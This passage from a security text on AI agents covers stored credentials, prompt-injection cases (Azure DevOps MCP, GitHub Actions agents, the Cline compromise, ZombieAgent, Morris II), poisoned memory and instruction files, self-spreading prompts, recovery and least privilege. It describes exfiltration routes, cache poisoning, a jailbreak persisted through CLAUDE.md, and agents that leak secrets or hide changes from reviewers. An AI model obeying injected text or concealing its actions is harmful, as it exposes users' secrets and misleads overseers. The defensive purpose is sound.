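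A hijacked agent may not need to find a password, because it can run a tool that is already logged in. An attacker who wants the password itself may also be able to get it, because the tool usually has to store its copy where the user's account can read it.

### Where the secrets are

An agent that can run commands can often access some of these secrets. The lifetimes are typical, and an organisation can change many of them.

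| Secret | Why it is there | What it opens | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys in environment variables | Programs read their settings from variables inherited from whatever started them | The services the software uses, such as a database or a language model | Until someone replaces the key, often months or years |
| Keys in configuration files | Tools save keys so that nobody has to type them | The same services, sometimes with an administrator's rights | Until someone replaces the key, while copies may stay in backups and old versions |
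| Login tokens | A tool saves one after the user signs in, so that she stays signed in | What the user may do in that service, or the part she approved | Hours to months, often with automatic renewal |
| Build-system tokens | The build service issues one to each job so that it can fetch code and report results | The project's repository, within limits that the project sets | Usually until the job ends |
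| Temporary cloud credentials | A cloud machine obtains them for itself, so that nobody has to store a key on it | Whatever the machine's role allows | Usually hours, but the machine can get new ones |

The last row is the plainest example of ambient authority. The cloud provider runs a service that issues credentials for the machine's role, at a network address that only programs on the machine are supposed to reach. The service generally requires no password, because being on the machine counts as proof of identity. This is safer than leaving a permanent key on the disk, but a hijacked agent's commands also run on the machine, so they can generally get the credentials too.

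Secrets also end up where their owners don't expect them. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, found that a standard step for downloading a project's code on GitHub's build machines wrote the job's token into a configuration file in the project folder, so an agent that could read that file could read the token. The machine's sandbox and network limits had blocked three simpler attempts to get a credential out.

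### Theft and misuse in place

An attacker who steals a credential can use it with his own tools, even after the agent's session has ended. But he first has to get it out of the agent's environment, and a block on outgoing traffic or a scan for text that looks like a key may stop him.

An attacker can also leave the credential where it is and have the agent use it. A scan for outgoing keys then finds nothing, and if the attacker only wants to delete or change something, no data has to leave. Short-lived credentials are little help if the agent's login renews itself. The service's log shows the usual user and machine. But the attacker has access only while he controls the agent, and he has to work through a model that may refuse or make mistakes.

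In July 2026 the security company Manifold demonstrated misuse in place on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and managing software projects. Microsoft supplies an MCP server that lets an agent work there with its user's permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent can reach resources including projects, work items, pull requests, builds and pipelines (automated build jobs).

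The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes an attack by someone with access to one project. The attacker opened a pull request there and put an instruction in its description that the website did not display but the MCP server passed to the agent. When a reviewer told her agent to review the change, it started a pipeline in a second project and read a confidential wiki page that the attacker had no right to open. It then posted the page as a comment on the pull request, where the attacker could read it. The attacker never obtained the reviewer's credential, and the agent had permission for every call it made. Manifold got the same result with Copilot CLI and Claude Code.

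Microsoft had already added spotlighting to the server for wiki pages and build logs, but the tool that fetches pull requests did not use it. The Hacker News found that the tool still lacked it on July 21. Adding it would help against crude injections, but spotlighting did little against the adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues tried.

The attacker couldn't get from one project to the other, but the agent could because the reviewer had access to both. A token valid only for the project under review would have kept the agent out of the wiki, whatever it read. An agent that reviews code may not need wikis at all. Administrators can also limit the server to certain kinds of content, according to Defra's *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, guidance from Britain's environment department.

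The attack also required an agent that ran tools without approval, which is how Manifold set it up. A reviewer might have refused a request to run a pipeline in an unrelated project.

### The lethal trifecta

In 2025 Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker needs all three to steal data by indirect injection. The untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions, the private data is the target, and the external channel sends the data to the attacker. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, even if the model follows every injected instruction.

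The trifecta applies to the email that asks for sales figures, EchoLeak and the Azure DevOps attack. The Azure case also shows that designers have to interpret "external communication" broadly. The stolen page went into a comment on the platform where the reviewer and the attacker both worked, so cutting the agent off from the rest of the internet would not have helped.

A destructive attack needs only untrusted content and an agent with the power to change something. The calendar note needed only an agent that could read it and delete files. Defra gives a more serious example, a bug report with a hidden instruction to delete the whole repository. An agent with no secrets and no internet connection could still do this if it had permission to delete. Isbarov and colleagues' claim that the trifecta is the precondition for prompt injection attacks is therefore too broad. Their own study includes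 attacks that manipulate an agent's judgement of proposed code, and these can succeed without any private data leaving.

A designer who applies the trifecta to one component at a time can also miss attacks that combine components. Suppose one automated job reads strangers' text but has no valuable secrets, while another has the secrets but reads only trusted files. Each looks safe on its own, but an attacker can steal the secrets if the first job can write something that the second later loads.

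### Agents in build pipelines

GitHub Actions is GitHub's service for running automated jobs in response to events in a repository. A new issue, for example, can start a job on a temporary machine. Many projects now use an agent in these jobs to sort issues or review pull requests. Isbarov and colleagues report that a code search in September 2026 found about 30,300 job definitions (workflows) that referred to Anthropic's ready-made component for running an agent this way, 2,200 that referred to OpenAI's and 1,600 that referred to Google's.

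These agents often have the whole trifecta: they read text from strangers, have a token for the repository and can post public comments. An attacker can start the agent by opening an issue or pull request, without waiting for a user to open anything.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, looked for such flaws in 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. Their tool traced whether an outsider's text could reach an agent's prompt or influence a later script. It reported 519 possible flaws, and the researchers confirmed that 496 were exploitable under their threat model, so at most 3.7% of the workflows had a confirmed flaw. They prioritized 187 of the previously unknown flaws for reporting, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 by the time of writing.

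Only 21 of the 1,033 reusable components examined had an explicit setting for who could trigger them. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, since 301 of the components did not use a language model.

Wang and colleagues also show that an attacker can exploit an agent even if it uses no tools. In an example adapted from the repository for OpenAI's Codex, the model only suggests labels for a new issue. A later job uses the model's answer to edit the issue, with the job's own permissions. An attacker who can influence the answer can therefore influence what that job does. Checking the answer against a fixed list of labels would limit the attacker to choosing a wrong label.

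Isbarov and colleagues ran eleven attack scenarios on real GitHub workflows with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Each company's agent was vulnerable to at least one high-severity attack in the configurations tested. Each scenario had the same outcome in all five repetitions.

The most serious attacks involved the instruction files that coding agents load at startup. A pull request can add or change such a file. If the job downloads the proposed version of the project before starting the agent, the harness loads the attacker's file as the project's own instructions. Models increasingly resist instructions in the text of a pull request, but the harness gives this file more authority than the pull request's text. Loading these files only from the project's approved version would prevent this attack.

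For Google's agent, the researchers changed the workflow's trigger so that jobs started by outside contributions could use the repository's secrets. The results for that agent therefore apply only to projects that have made the same choice.

The study also compared the real outcomes with predictions from three simulated benchmarks. Of 69 attack methods, 14 worked on the real system. AgentDojo missed ten of those 14, and the other two benchmarks missed all of them, mainly because the simulated machines lacked the credentials found on real ones. AgentDojo also predicted success for eight attacks that the real sandbox or network limits blocked. Fourteen successes are too few to estimate a precise error rate, but a low score in a simulated office is weak evidence about the risk to an agent on a build machine.

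Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University also obtained credentials from agents made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that the agents returned the secrets in comments or code changes on GitHub, so the attacker didn't need a server. GitHub's agent had a filter for secrets in environment variables, a scanner for leaked keys and a firewall, and Guan got past all three. The filter hid the secrets from the agent's commands but left them in another program on the same machine. The firewall had to let the agent save code to GitHub, and the secrets left that way. GitHub has since announced plans for secrets with a narrower scope.

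A person can also start the attack without knowing it. The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (2026) describes a flaw in GitHub's online development machines. When a developer opened one of these machines from an issue, the harness gave Copilot the issue's text as its prompt. An instruction hidden in the issue could then make Copilot send the repository's token to an attacker. Microsoft has since patched the flaw.

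### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of users. On December 21, 2025, its developers added a GitHub Actions workflow that ran Claude as an agent to sort new issues. The workflow gave Claude access to a shell and put each issue's title directly into the prompt. Any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026. He tried several more times to reach the company but got no answer, and he published the details in *Clinejection* on February 9. The project published its own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), on February 24.

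The issue-sorting job's GitHub token could read the code and edit issues but not change the code. The only other secret directly exposed was a key for Anthropic's service. As Willison (2026) noted, the job lacked the credentials for publishing releases, which should have limited the damage.

The issue-sorting job shared a cache with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. The cache stored software components so that jobs did not have to download them each time. The issue-sorting job's token could not change the project's code, but the job could still write to the cache. An attacker who could run commands in that job could put altered components in the cache. The nightly job would then load them and run the attacker's code with access to its publishing credentials.

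Those credentials also worked for Cline's ordinary releases. Two of the stores that distribute Cline tie credentials to a publisher rather than to a single product. On npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, Cline used the same package name for both kinds of release.

Khan tested the first step on his own copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 ran his planted code in every attempt. Rizwan confirms the shell access, the shared cache and the route to the publishing credentials. The evidence that somebody followed this route is strong but circumstantial. Khan found that nightly jobs between January 31 and February 3 had failed in ways that matched the traces of a known cache-tampering tool. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from January 28 whose title contained an injection similar to Khan's tests. Khan had run those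 tests in a public repository, where the attacker probably found the idea. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, the exact method of the theft has not been publicly confirmed.

The dates affect who is to blame. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes an unknown actor exploiting the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. The unauthorised release did appear then, but the issue that Bargury found predates the disclosure by twelve days, so Khan's article probably didn't tip off the attacker, though his public test repository may have.

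Cline removed the issue-sorting workflow within 30 minutes of the article and began replacing its credentials, but someone deleted the wrong npm token. The exposed token was still active but did not appear on the management page that Cline used to check its work, so the page showed no active tokens. On February 10, Khan forwarded an anonymous claim that stolen Cline credentials still worked. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked them all.

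On February 17 someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool, with an added step that installed the agent OpenClaw on users' machines. That version was available for about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Rizwan says that OpenClaw is legitimate software and that the attacker changed nothing else in Cline except the version number. The harm was small because the attacker chose to add OpenClaw, when they could have used the same token to publish malicious code.

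| Link in the chain | How well established | Repair that would have broken it |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's issue title reaches the agent | Confirmed by Khan and Cline | Let only trusted users start the agent |
| The agent runs the attacker's code | Reproduced by Khan on a copy | Give the agent no shell or write access |
| The code reaches the nightly job through the cache | Route confirmed by Cline, use suggested by failed jobs | Use no shared cache in jobs with publishing credentials |
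| The nightly job's credentials can publish ordinary releases | Confirmed by Khan | Publish test versions under a separate name and credential |
| The npm token still works on February 17 | Confirmed by Cline | Revoke the right token and test that it no longer works |

Removing the shell was the best early fix, because an agent needs very little access to read and label an issue. Rizwan describes what Cline had done as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Keeping the cache out of release jobs would also have protected the credentials from attackers who got in another way. But if the attacker already had the token by early February, only revoking it would have prevented the release.

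Cline told Khan that production releases needed a maintainer's approval, but that rule governed Cline's own release process, and someone with the npm token could publish without that approval. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens.

### Secrets exposed without an attacker

An agent can expose a secret while doing what its user asked. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes a coding assistant that exposed production passwords and access tokens for a human resources system during a routine code review. The assistant had read entire configuration files in ten separate sessions. When it couldn't find the file it was looking for, it collected all the machine's environment variables, which contained live passwords.

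This case involves no untrusted content, so it falls outside the trifecta. A model that resisted every injection could still expose passwords in the same way. The cause is ambient authority combined with a careless search. Whatever a command prints goes into the model's context, which the harness normally sends to the company that runs the model and may also save in a transcript. If the agent reads a poisoned page later in the same session, the passwords are already in the context, so the attacker doesn't have to make the agent search for them. Code review rarely requires production passwords, so the owner could have kept them off that machine.

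Approval prompts can leak secrets too. Claude Code asks before it runs a command, and the developer can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". The harness then saves the exact command, including any password it contains, in a settings file in the project folder. The security company Apiiro found 104,185 of these files publicly available on GitHub, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*. About 2% of the repositories with these files exposed secrets, 2,539 in all, including an administrator's key for a database vendor's cloud account and the owner password for a database of medical records.

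Claude Code tries to keep the file private by adding it to a list of files that version-control software ignores. That list stays on the developer's machine, so it doesn't protect copies of the project on other computers. It also doesn't protect a file that someone has already committed. Common scanners for leaked secrets often miss the ones in this file because they look for the distinctive formats of keys, and a password inside a command can look like any other word. Claude had helped commit the file in 539 of the 1,105 repositories for which Cybernews gives this detail. Anthropic said it was looking into ways to prevent the problem.

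Attackers already use agents to look for secrets of this kind. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used an agent framework called ARTEX to search GitHub for the secrets that applications use to log in to an organisation's systems. Other agents then used the compromised applications to act inside the organisations.

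## How a compromise lasts and spreads

An attacker's instructions, like a stolen token, can outlast the agent's session. Closing the session clears the model's context, but the next session builds a new context from documents, saved memories, instruction files and settings, any of which a hijacked agent may have changed.

### Where influence survives

| Place | What reactivates it | How to find it | How to remove it |
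|---|---|---|---|
| Stored documents, such as emails, calendar entries and wiki pages | A search or request that retrieves the document | Check logs of what the agent retrieved, then search for similar text | Delete the document and any copy in the search index |
| The agent's long-term memory | Every new conversation, or a search of the memory | Read the saved entries and trace where each came from | Delete the entry, or the whole memory if its origin is unclear |
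| Instruction files | Starting the agent in that folder | Compare the file with the last version that someone approved | Restore that version |
| The agent's settings | Starting the agent, sometimes in any folder | Look for unfamiliar servers, web addresses and automatic commands | Restore settings from before the attack |
| The operating system, after the attacker's code has run | Starting the machine, logging in or a timer | Inspect start-up programs, scheduled tasks and new accounts | Rebuild the machine |

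Brodt and colleagues distinguish persistence that depends on retrieval from persistence that doesn't. A poisoned email stays in the mailbox without the agent having to save anything, but it affects the agent only when a search brings it into the context, which depends on what the user asks about. An entry in ChatGPT's saved memories, by contrast, can influence every conversation, whatever the topic.

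Suppose an agent retrieves a poisoned email in 5% of its sessions and obeys it in 20% of those, so the chance that it obeys in any one session is 1%. If the sessions are independent, the chance that it obeys at least once in n sessions is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% after 100 sessions. If the harness loads the same text in every session, the chance is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or 89% after ten sessions.

Persistence of the second kind, which Brodt and colleagues write "guarantees" reactivation, guarantees only that the text will be in the context. The model may still refuse to follow it.

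Attackers can also make retrieval of a planted memory more likely. *InjecMEM* (2026) describes an attack that plants a memory in a single interaction. The planted text combines an anchor, which gets the memory system to return the text later, with a command that the researchers trained to keep working in long and varied prompts. The same command worked on different versions of a model. The experiments mostly took place in controlled environments and used harmless target outputs.

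### Rules that an agent saves

Suppose an agent imports a note with an instruction to name Harbor Clearing as the recipient in future expense summaries, and saves this as a standing rule. After someone deletes the note, the user starts a new session and asks for a summary of an expense report whose records name Northstar Travel. The agent writes a complete summary, but names Harbor Clearing. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) use this example in *MemHarmBench* to introduce a benchmark of 288 cases. They ran the cases three times on OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

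Once a rule from outside content had entered the agent's memory, the agent followed it in 59% to 76% of later sessions, depending on the combination of agent and model. On average, in 56% of those sessions, the agent made the attacker's choice, finished the task, and left nothing irregular in the record of its actions.

These rates exclude cases in which the agent never saved the rule. The researchers also told the agent in the first session to adopt a workflow convention, and prompted it once more if the rule didn't appear in memory. This made saving an outsider's rule seem like part of the agent's task, so an agent that merely comes across a poisoned page would probably save the rule less often.

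Waiting for a saved rule to lose its effect is unreliable. In a separate test, the researchers compared Claude Code's choices immediately after the first session with its choices after four unrelated sessions. Among the cases where it had saved the rule, it followed the rule 70% of the time at first and 60% later with GPT-5, and 62.5% at first and 50% later with Gemini. With each model, it stopped following the rule in nine cases but started following it in three others.

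Reading through the memory can also miss signs of a compromise. In a test with images and text on web pages, the agent made the attacker's choice six times with images and six times with text even though the check had not found the full rule in its memory. Wang, Feng and colleagues suggest that the check missed some influence or that the influence reached the agent by another route. A few of these cases may also be due to chance, since the agent made the same choice 2.5% of the time after seeing a clean image.

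### Instruction files

Coding agents load an instruction file at startup, called AGENTS.md for Codex and CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted rules in the workspace of a fictional software engineer and then gave the agents ordinary tasks. One rule, in the startup file, required every new program to print the user's private key. Another, in a preferences file that the agent opens only if it chooses to, required an old software package with known security flaws.

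Each agent did a programming task, an unrelated task and then a second programming task. The table shows how often it followed each rule in the two programming tasks, and how often the rule was still in the workspace at the end. Each result comes from ten trials.

| Model | Key rule followed | Key rule still there | Package rule followed | Package rule still there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60%, then 100% | 100% | 80%, then 10% | 100% |
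| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0%, then 0% | 100% | 70%, then 90% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30%, then 0% | 0% | 0%, then 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0%, then 0% | 20% | 80%, then 10% | 100% |

Opus 4.7 never printed the key, but it left the rule in place every time. In another test, it recognised a planted rule, ignored it and asked the user whether to delete it. Caution about editing a user's files is reasonable, but the rule then stays for the next session, which may run on a weaker model. Ten trials are too few to show that a model is safe, because an attack that works 26% of the time would still fail in all ten about 5% of the time.

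Haiku's rise from 60% to 100% shows how an attack can become more effective as an agent copies it. In the first task, Haiku often copied the key-printing code into a new program. In the last task, it found that code in the project, which made the rule look like normal practice. Deleting the rule from the instruction file would have left the copy in place. GPT-5.2 similarly moved the package rule from the preferences file into AGENTS.md, which loads every time, although it didn't install the package.

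The planted rules were in place before these tests began. Gadgil and colleagues also tried to get agents to write such rules into their own files after reading outside content, but this didn't easily succeed. In *IssueTrojanBench*, a blog post about the benchmark of the same name, Vaughan (2026) reports that issues asking a coding agent to write permissive rules into AGENTS.md succeeded 84.7% of the time. The results may differ because agents treat an issue as an assignment and other outside content as information, but the two tests are too different to confirm this.

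An attacker can also write the instruction file without persuading a model. In *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, NVIDIA's security testers describe a malicious software library that detected it was running inside Codex and wrote an AGENTS.md file. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the user's program and left the change out of its summary for human reviewers. OpenAI replied that this did not significantly add to the risk from a compromised library. The attacker was already running code, but the instruction file turned that access into a hidden change in the project's source code, which would remain after someone removed the library. NVIDIA recommends pinning libraries to exact versions and monitoring instruction files for unexpected changes.

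The person who writes the file may also be the agent's own user. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*, a Finnish article on a 2026 report by the security company Check Point, describes an attacker who broke into the systems of nine Mexican government agencies using Claude Code. When Claude refused at first, he put instructions for security testing in CLAUDE.md. Every later session adopted them, so he didn't have to repeat the jailbreak. He wrote 1,088 prompts, and the AI executed 5,317 commands over 34 sessions.

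### The file in the Downloads folder

In *Markdown Is the New Executable*, the security company Forever described an instruction file found on a customer's computer. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) dates the report to October 22, 2026. Forever's software had stopped a coding agent from installing function-color, a malicious npm package. The researchers traced the instruction to install it to an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent was working. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, and nobody knew how it had got there.

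Forever suspects that the file came from a website. Common browsers save files to Downloads without asking where to put each one, so a page can place a text file there without a click. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a downloaded program, but that protection doesn't cover plain text. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the news site Bleeping Computer used a harmless file to confirm that a page can save a file this way. The test makes the route plausible but doesn't prove that the customer's file arrived by it.

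The researchers then opened Codex in a folder with the attacker's file and gave it unrelated tasks. In more than 90% of attempts, Codex installed the package named in the file before it started the user's task. Most of these tests used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. Codex follows an instruction file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there. Codex refused a short request to install a package, so the file's length and dull tone also mattered.

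Codex had also changed its own settings, which apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session ran the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened. Deleting the file in Downloads that caused the change would not have stopped this, because the changed settings would have remained.

Forever used a separate instruction file for Claude Code, aimed at sending its requests to a server that the researchers controlled. The file presented the required settings change as part of a company's internal network, and Claude Code made the change about 50% of the time. Each request carries the user's login token, and the researchers used a captured token to take over the account without running any code on the victim's machine. The next time Claude Code started in that folder, the server could reply in place of the model and have Claude Code run commands outside the sandbox. In about a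 fifth of tests, a helper agent connected to the server immediately, so the researchers could run code in the same session.

The two rates measure different attacks, so they don't show how much safer Claude Code is. Both come from tests by one security firm, which sells software for monitoring agents. The firm's customer data suggest that many people are exposed, since about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes. The data don't show how many have encountered such a file.

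Forever's researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because an agent that follows its folder's instruction file is working as designed. According to Clubic, both companies advise users to start agents in the relevant project folder, never in Downloads, and to keep approvals and the sandbox on. Help Net Security attributes much the same advice to Forever. The companies could still change the design, for example by making the harness ask the user before it loads an instruction file that came from the web.

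### Settings that work without the model

An instruction file works only if the model follows it, but the harness applies settings itself, so a model that would refuse the attacker's request may never see it. A hook, for example, is a setting that makes the harness run a command at a fixed point, such as the start of a session. Datadog Security Labs describes three malicious npm packages that installed hooks in Claude Code, which ran whenever someone reopened a compromised project. Deleting the package doesn't delete the hooks it installed. Codex now requires the user to review and approve hooks, presumably in response to this risk.

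Cisco demonstrated a similar attack, described by Gadgil and colleagues, in which a malicious package changed Claude Code's global memory files and one of its hooks. These changes kept the attack active in every project and after a restart. Anthropic blocked that method in version 2.1.50. Check Point found a flaw that let a project's settings file run a command as soon as Claude Code opened the project. ETN reports that exploiting it no longer works either.

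Ordinary security software may not recognise such files as dangerous. Google Cloud describes a file in a supposed coding challenge that led a code editor to download and run hidden code. Security engines failed to detect the file for several days after it was first submitted to VirusTotal, which scans files with many such engines. Google later linked the file to a known threat actor.

Once the attacker's code has run, it can also persist the way other malware does, through start-up programs and scheduled tasks. These don't depend on the agent, so the attacker's program would still run if the user uninstalled Codex or Claude Code.

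### ZombieAgent

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes flaws in ChatGPT that let an attack use the chatbot's memory and spread by email. Zvika Babo, a researcher at the security company, reported the flaws in September 2025. OpenAI fixed them in mid-December, and Radware published the details on January 8, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026).

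In the persistent version, the user shared a poisoned document with ChatGPT once. From then on, ChatGPT had a rule in its memory that it should read a particular email before answering any question and follow the instructions in it. BeyondMachines explains that ChatGPT then read the attacker's email at the start of every later conversation and leaked data. The rule contained no instructions to steal data, so someone reading the memory might have mistaken it for an odd preference. Deleting either the rule or the email would have stopped the attack.

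OpenAI had earlier stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses, so Babo got data out by supplying a set of complete addresses, one for each character. The order in which ChatGPT opened them spelled out the stolen text. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from opening a link in an email unless the link appears in a well-known public index or the user has supplied it. This blocks that method of sending data out, but it doesn't delete a rule already saved in someone's ChatGPT.

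The attack email spread by having ChatGPT collect addresses from the victim's inbox, and the same email then went to those people. Radware warns that companies would struggle to detect the attack because it happens in OpenAI's cloud, out of reach of their own security tools.

### Prompts that copy themselves

The classic demonstration of self-copying is Morris II, which researchers published in March 2024 and named after the 1988 internet worm. It targeted email assistants that search old messages for material to use in replies. An infected email stayed in the mailbox until the assistant retrieved it. Its text then got the model to leak data and copy the text into the outgoing email. The recipient's assistant stored that email and could retrieve it later.

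The attack's persistence depended on retrieval, and the attack could also reach other people. Brodt and colleagues also list Prompt Infection, an October 2024 demonstration in which an injection passed from agent to agent within one system. AgentHopper, a later example they list, spread between coding agents. An injection in a code repository hijacked an agent, which then copied the injection into other repositories through Git, the software that developers use to share changes. Each infected repository could then expose the agents of other developers who worked on it.

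Whether a self-copying prompt dies out depends on R, the average number of new agents that each infected agent infects. Suppose each infected assistant sends 20 emails before someone cleans it up, 30% of the recipients have an assistant that reads them, and 10% of those assistants obey. Then R = 20 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.6, and the expected total number of infected assistants, including the first, is 1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. If each sends 50 emails before cleanup, R is 1.5, and the attack can keep growing until it runs short of vulnerable assistants.

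Persistence therefore makes spread more likely, because an infected agent has longer to pass the prompt on. Halving the share of assistants that follow the prompt would cut R from 1.5 to 0.75, ending the outbreak even though many assistants would remain vulnerable. But the chances of following it are correlated across agents. If most people use the same model, a prompt that works on one assistant may work on nearly all of them.

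### Remote control through fetched instructions

A planted rule normally does only what the attacker wrote in advance. An attacker can remove that limit with a rule that makes the agent fetch new instructions, as in the ChatGPT attack that checked a GitHub page for them. The attacker can then find out what the agent has access to before deciding what to steal. A defender who finds the rule can see where the instructions come from, but not what earlier ones were unless a log or an old copy of the page survives.

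Only two of the 36 incidents that Brodt and colleagues reviewed achieved this through prompts. One was that ChatGPT attack. The other was Reprompt, a January 2026 attack on Microsoft Copilot that began with a prompt inside a web link and then fetched further instructions. Reprompt lasted only for the session, so it gave the attacker remote control without persistence in the usual sense.

The count of two depends on how strictly one applies the definition. ZombieAgent's rule identified the attacker's email by its subject line, so the attacker could presumably have changed the instructions by sending another email with the same subject. Brodt and colleagues classify ZombieAgent as persistent but not remotely controlled.

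An attacker who can run code on the machine has little need for this method, since an ordinary program can do the same thing, as it did on Devin's machine. In Forever's test of Claude Code, the changed setting let the researchers' server answer in place of the model, so an attacker in that position doesn't have to persuade the model of anything.

Regular requests to the same unfamiliar address at the start of a session are a warning sign. Blocking the address stops new instructions from arriving from it, but the saved rule remains and may contain other instructions.

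### Recovery

Stopping the agent is the right first step because it prevents further tool calls. The owner should then disconnect the machine and, before deleting anything, copy the session logs, memory and settings, which may be the only record of which files the agent read and what it changed.

The owner should revoke every credential that the agent could have read or used, not just those known to be stolen. Forever advises anyone who finds a planted instruction file to assume that the login token has leaked. The owner should revoke the credentials at once from a different, clean machine, and keep the replacements off the affected one until that machine is clean. If Claude Code still sends its requests to the attacker's server, the first request after a new login will include the new token. As the Cline case showed, the owner must also test that the old credentials no longer work.

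The agent's memory comes next. Deleting one suspicious entry is enough only if the owner can tell where all the others came from. Otherwise, clearing the whole memory and rebuilding it from trusted notes is safer, though the agent loses useful preferences. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, false notes about a user's habits led agents to do things they would normally refuse, so even an entry that looks harmless needs a known source.

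Instruction files and settings should go back to a version from before the agent first read the attacker's text, because the most recent backup may already contain the change. The search for changes has to cover the agent's computer-wide settings as well as the project's, since Codex's changed settings affected every folder in Forever's tests. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* lists signs to look for, including altered commands and a proxy or service address that the user didn't set.

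If the attacker's code has run, cleaning individual files is not enough, because the code may have changed the tools the owner would use to look for it. Forever says that a computer on which function-color was installed should be treated as compromised. The safest course is to erase the machine and reinstall its software from trusted sources. If no code ran and the attack changed only a cloud assistant's memory, as in ZombieAgent, rebuilding the user's laptop would not undo the change.

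The last search is for what the agent wrote elsewhere, including code changes, comments, wiki pages, sent emails, shared caches and other agents' memories. It may also have created new keys or accounts, which keep working after the owner revokes the old ones. The logs give a starting point, but an attacker with a stolen token may have made other changes from his own machine, so the owner also needs the records of each service the token could reach. This search should come before any agent resumes work, because a rebuilt machine can pick up the same instructions as soon as its agent opens an infected repository.

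## Least privilege for agents

The fewer systems an agent can reach, the less its owner has to revoke and rebuild after an attack. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, proposed that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error, and leaves fewer programs to check when someone misuses a privilege. They also proposed that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it, and should check every access. These principles apply equally to a hijacked agent and one that makes a mistake, because they don't depend on why a program misbehaves.

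### Why agents strain the principle

Organisations usually grant people permissions by role rather than by task. A developer role, for example, covers everything a developer might need to do in a year. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), organisations use roles because nobody could change a person's permissions for every task. But an agent's tasks arrive as text, so software could read each one as it arrives and work out which permissions it needs.

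However, the user's request often doesn't reveal what the task will require. In an example from *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email titled "TODOs for the week". At first the agent only needs permission to find that email. The instructions turn out to be to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent now needs more permissions because of text in an email, which is also how an injection arrives.

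A shell is harder to restrict than a tool with one function. An email tool only sends email, and a rule can limit the recipients, but a shell can run almost any program on the machine. Allowing only certain programs may not narrow this much. For example, an agent that is allowed to run Python can run any program written in Python, which can do nearly everything the shell can.

Many users give agents broad permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. It also reports that 5% had allowed every command and another 43% had allowed an interpreter such as Python, but doesn't specify whether these are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. On either reading, at least 48% of the people who wrote a rule had in effect approved everything.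 A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Add-ons can also do more than they need to. A skill is a package of instructions and code that teaches an agent a particular job. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills and confirmed that 6,590 of them, or 9.6%, took actions beyond what their tasks required. An agent with ten randomly chosen skills would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.904¹⁰) of having at least one that did this. This is only a rough guide because people don't choose skills at random. The study also didn't measure what else the agents could access.

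### What each control removes

| Control | Step it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer tools | Any step that needs a missing tool | Misuse of the remaining tools, including a shell that can replace most missing ones |
| Limits on arguments | Aiming a permitted tool at the wrong file, account or recipient | Harm within the permitted values, and free text such as the body of a message |
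| Read-only defaults | Deleting or changing data, and planting text for later sessions | Theft of anything the agent can read and has a way to send out |
| A separate identity for the agent | Use of the user's other permissions | Everything the agent's own identity may do |
| Credentials that cover one task and expire soon | Later use of a stolen credential, or use on another system | Misuse during the task |
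| A broker that makes the authenticated request | Theft of the credential | Harmful requests that the broker accepts |

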